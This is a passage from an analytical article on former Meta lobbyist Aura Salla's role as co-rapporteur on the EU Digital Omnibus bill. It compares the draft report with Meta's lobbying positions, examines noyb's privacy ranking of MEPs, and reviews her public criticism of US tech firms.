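The call to replace Salla failed. ITRE's coordinators have given no publicly known reply to the watchdogs' letter, and she went on to write Parliament's draft report with Kaljurand. In October 2026 GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, a website run by the Vienna privacy group noyb, still listed her as ITRE's co-rapporteur. No rule required the coordinators to answer the letter or vote on it. The political groups left her in place, but that is not a ruling on whether she has a conflict of interest.

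### Where the bill stands

The two rapporteurs published their draft on 25 June. Tar (2026) reports in *EU lawmakers' first draft sets stage for changes to Digital Omnibus package* that they presented it in committee on 13 July, with negotiations on amendments to follow after the summer. Other MEPs had until 15 July to propose changes, and disagreed widely. Ströbele Romero (2026) wrote on 6 October in *Einigung absehbar*, an article for the German news site netzpolitik.org, that the camps in Parliament were still far apart.

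The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reported that the Council, which represents the national governments, announced its negotiating position on 21 October. MediaLaws' *Digital Omnibus legislative tracker* (2026) lists a vote on 10 November in IMCO, which only gives an opinion on this bill, but none in ITRE or LIBE. Parliament apparently still had no position to take into talks with the Council in early December.

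### The joint draft report

The draft was stricter on privacy than the Commission's text in several places. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) describes it as the outcome of negotiations between the two committees. The draft largely kept the safeguards on people's data rights and automated decisions from an earlier LIBE draft.

A summary in the Austrian Federal Economic Chamber's (WKO) *AIG Newsletter 6 July 2026* lists stronger safeguards on biometric checks and on access to data by public bodies and non-EU countries. It also lists tighter limits on using data for advertising, profiling and AI training, all of which Meta does. It is unclear from the wording whether those limits would apply to every company or only to data intermediaries, which pass data between those who hold it and those who want to use it.

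The safeguards on data rights and automated decisions came from LIBE's side, so they are better evidence of Kaljurand's views than of Salla's. The new material MLex lists concerns data intermediaries, oversight under the Data Act and cybersecurity, which are closer to ITRE's usual work. Salla may have accepted the privacy text in return for those parts, or she may have agreed with it. Either way, she put her name to a text that probably suits Meta less on data rights and automated decisions than the Commission's version.

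On 1 July, Salla and Oliver Schenk, the EPP's shadow rapporteur in LIBE, hosted a hearing on the bill. In its invitation, the EPP Group described the bill as a way to foster innovation and AI and to ease compliance for businesses.

One amendment in the draft would set a stricter limit for the largest platforms on exclusive deals in which a company digitises a cultural collection and gets sole use of the copies for a time. Under current EU law, such deals should "in general" last no more than ten years. The draft would make ten years a firm limit and cut it to five for gatekeepers, the very large companies, including Meta, that must follow the Digital Markets Act.

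COMMUNIA, an association that defends the public domain, welcomed the amendment in *Draft Digital Omnibus report* (2026) but objected that the draft still allows renewals in some cases. The amendment is some evidence against the suspicion that Salla shields big technology companies, but it would probably have little effect on Meta, since digitising library books is much more Google's business.

### The provisions that matter to Meta

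On 17 December 2025, two months before Salla became rapporteur, Meta emailed a paper of suggested amendments to Estonia's justice ministry, which registered it as a public document. Meta's *Digital Omnibus proposal* (2025) called the main GDPR changes "positive but insufficient".

| Provision | Commission, November 2025 | Meta, December 2025 | Council, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of personal data | Data is not personal for an organisation that cannot reasonably identify the person | Keep the change and widen it | Keep the current definition |
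| AI training | Allow it under legitimate interest, with listed safeguards | Keep the change, with fewer conditions | Opposed in April, accepted in October |
| Cookies | Consent, with four exemptions | Allow any legal basis in the GDPR | Change the rules on third-party cookies |
| Browser consent signals | Websites must respect them | Delete | Planned in June to delete |

Salla's own position on each point is harder to establish because the joint draft is a compromise between two rapporteurs, and other MEPs' positions may differ from hers.

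The Commission drew on a September 2025 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice for its definition of personal data. The court held that pseudonymised data is not personal "in all cases and for every person", according to *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026). Meta wanted the law to take account of the cost, time and technology needed to identify someone, and to specify that data does not become personal for a recipient merely because the sender could identify the people in it.

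*EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker* (Tar, 2026) reported on 1 July that Kaljurand opposed any change to the definition of personal data. *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* (White) reported that the governments later decided to keep the current definition and add standards for pseudonymisation. If Salla backed the Commission's wording, she would be agreeing with Meta, but she could also cite the court.

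The Commission's article on AI training includes safeguards such as data minimisation and an unconditional right to object. Meta wanted to keep the article but argued that specifying safeguards in it "restricts flexibility and may stifle innovation". The company also objected to the exception for national laws that require consent. It thought the reference to children was unnecessary because the GDPR already requires special consideration for vulnerable groups.

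In April the governments opposed adding the article, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. Rudl (2026) reported in *EU-Länder einig beim Daten-Omnibus* that six months later they had agreed to allow AI training on personal data. The Council, where Salla has no vote, therefore moved in Meta's favour on this point. Her influence will matter more if Parliament adopts tighter limits, because she and Kaljurand would then have to defend them in closed-door negotiations.

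Meta disagreed with the Commission most sharply over cookies. The Commission would exempt four purposes from consent, including security and a website's own audience measurement, and would bar a company from asking again for six months after a refusal. Meta wanted to rely on legitimate interest for measurement and analytics more broadly, and to delete the article on browser consent signals. Dachwitz (2026) reports in *Online-Tracking* that by June the Council planned to delete that article after intensive lobbying, and names Germany and Google as opponents of the article. Support for deletion would therefore be weak evidence of any special tie to Meta.

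The joint draft differs most clearly from Meta's paper in how it treats automated decisions. Meta wanted the GDPR's restrictions to apply only to decisions that determine a person's legal status or rights, or that have a comparably serious and lasting effect. The rapporteurs kept most of the safeguards LIBE's draft had proposed.

### Salla's place in noyb's ranking

On 12 October noyb published a score for every MEP who had proposed changes to the bill's GDPR and ePrivacy provisions. The group campaigns against much of the bill, and its chairman, Max Schrems, became known for his legal cases against Facebook, so it is not a neutral judge. According to noyb's *Ranking*, the group examined more than 1,000 amendments and counted the changes it judged would strengthen or weaken privacy.

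The scores on the site match the number of strengthening changes minus the number of weakening ones. Salla has −35, the eighth-lowest score of any MEP. The seven MEPs below her and the nine immediately above her all belong to the EPP.

| | Weaken privacy | Neutral | Strengthen privacy | Score | Share that weaken privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aura Salla | 43 | 43 | 8 | −35 | 46% |
| Axel Voss (EPP), lowest score | 76 | 26 | 9 | −67 | 68% |
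| EPP, Salla's group | 248 | 100 | 24 | −224 | 67% |
| European Conservatives and Reformists | 89 | 71 | 25 | −64 | 48% |
| Renew | 30 | 58 | 30 | 0 | 25% |
| Social democrats, Kaljurand's group | 25 | 105 | 37 | +12 | 15% |

This kind of score depends heavily on how many amendments an MEP signs. The share of changes that weaken privacy, calculated from noyb's figures, was lower for Salla than for her group as a whole. This is possibly because noyb credited her with changes from the joint draft, which would explain her unusually large number of neutral changes.

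The site also seems to count a shared amendment once for every MEP who signed it. The five lowest-scoring EPP members have 288 weakening changes between them, more than the 248 recorded for the entire group. Some of Salla's 43 may therefore be amendments that colleagues wrote and she supported.

Even so, at least by noyb's criteria, the result fits poorly with her February promise that the new rules would continue to protect people's rights. It is much weaker evidence that she is helping Meta. A count of amendments cannot establish for whom an MEP is working, although Schrems said the ranking showed who was "working on behalf of big tech". Enough of her EPP colleagues scored as badly or worse that the party's general support for lighter rules could explain her score. Connecting it with her old job would require matching her amendments to Meta's paper and showing that she followed the company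 where her party did not.

### Her statements about American companies

Salla has sharply criticized Meta, her former employer, in 2026. At a Politico event in Brussels on 5 May, she said Europe needed to "get rid of" Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Apple and Meta and concentrate on European firms. She complained that the American companies were "just fooling around with us" over the Digital Services Act and other rules. When asked whether the EU should retaliate with export sanctions on European chipmaking technology, she agreed. "I think we should be much more brutal," she said, adding that this was perhaps protectionist.

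These quotations come only from a short article on Gript, an Irish news site. The article was unsympathetic to EU technology regulation. It gives little of the surrounding discussion, so it may have left out qualifications Salla made.

Salla was calmer in her July interview with the Finnish weekly Suomen Kuvalehti, but just as critical of her former employer. If Meta left Europe, mainly social media influencers would miss it, she told Rämö (2026) in *Suojelemme samppanjaa ja juustoja, mutta emme ymmärrä datan arvoa, sanoo Aura Salla* ("We protect champagne and cheeses but don't understand the value of data, says Aura Salla"). She recalled that Meta's leaders were interested in politics mainly when it slowed down their business, and that some American colleagues had a very limited understanding of Europe.

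The same interview supports part of her critics' description of her old job. Rämö writes that Salla dealt constantly with Mark Zuckerberg and advised him before his meetings with EU commissioners, so she was evidently close to the company's leadership as well as its Brussels lobbyists.

In 2024 Salla had argued that US companies should be regulated first at home. In May her position was far more hostile, and she wanted to push them out of the European market. Donald Trump's return to power is one likely reason for the change, and she referred to his conduct in her answer about sanctions. In both years, however, she put little faith in European regulation as the way to control American companies.

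The remarks partly answer her critics. They are hard to reconcile with lingering loyalty to Meta, and would be unwise if she hoped to work there again. But she had good reason to distance herself from the company after February, and talking about expelling it does not commit her to any position on the Digital Omnibus. Her work on the bill is better evidence of what she would do for or against Meta.

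Salla argues for lighter rules because she says the present ones hurt European companies most. She told Rämö that Google, Amazon, Apple and Meta have "huge armies of lawyers" to contest how the rules apply, while European companies have nothing comparable. The watchdogs draw the opposite conclusion. LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll back of digital rights*, which predates her May remarks, argued that weak digital rules strengthen Google, Microsoft and Meta and make it harder for Europe to become independent of them. The groups that signed the letter have made no publicly known response to her remarks in May and July.

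Both arguments can be right about different parts of the bill. Having to report fewer data breaches to regulators, and having longer to report them, would help a small company without a legal department. But noyb warned in September that US corporations would be the main winners from the change on AI training, as *Digitale Enteignung* (Dachwitz, 2026) reported. Meta would benefit even if Salla supported the change only for the sake of European companies.

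She could avoid much of this problem by seeking relief for smaller companies but not for gatekeepers. Her draft already sets a stricter limit on digitisation deals for gatekeepers. A similar distinction for AI training would fit her remarks in May. Meta would probably oppose it, because the company argued in its December paper against AI Act obligations that vary with company size.
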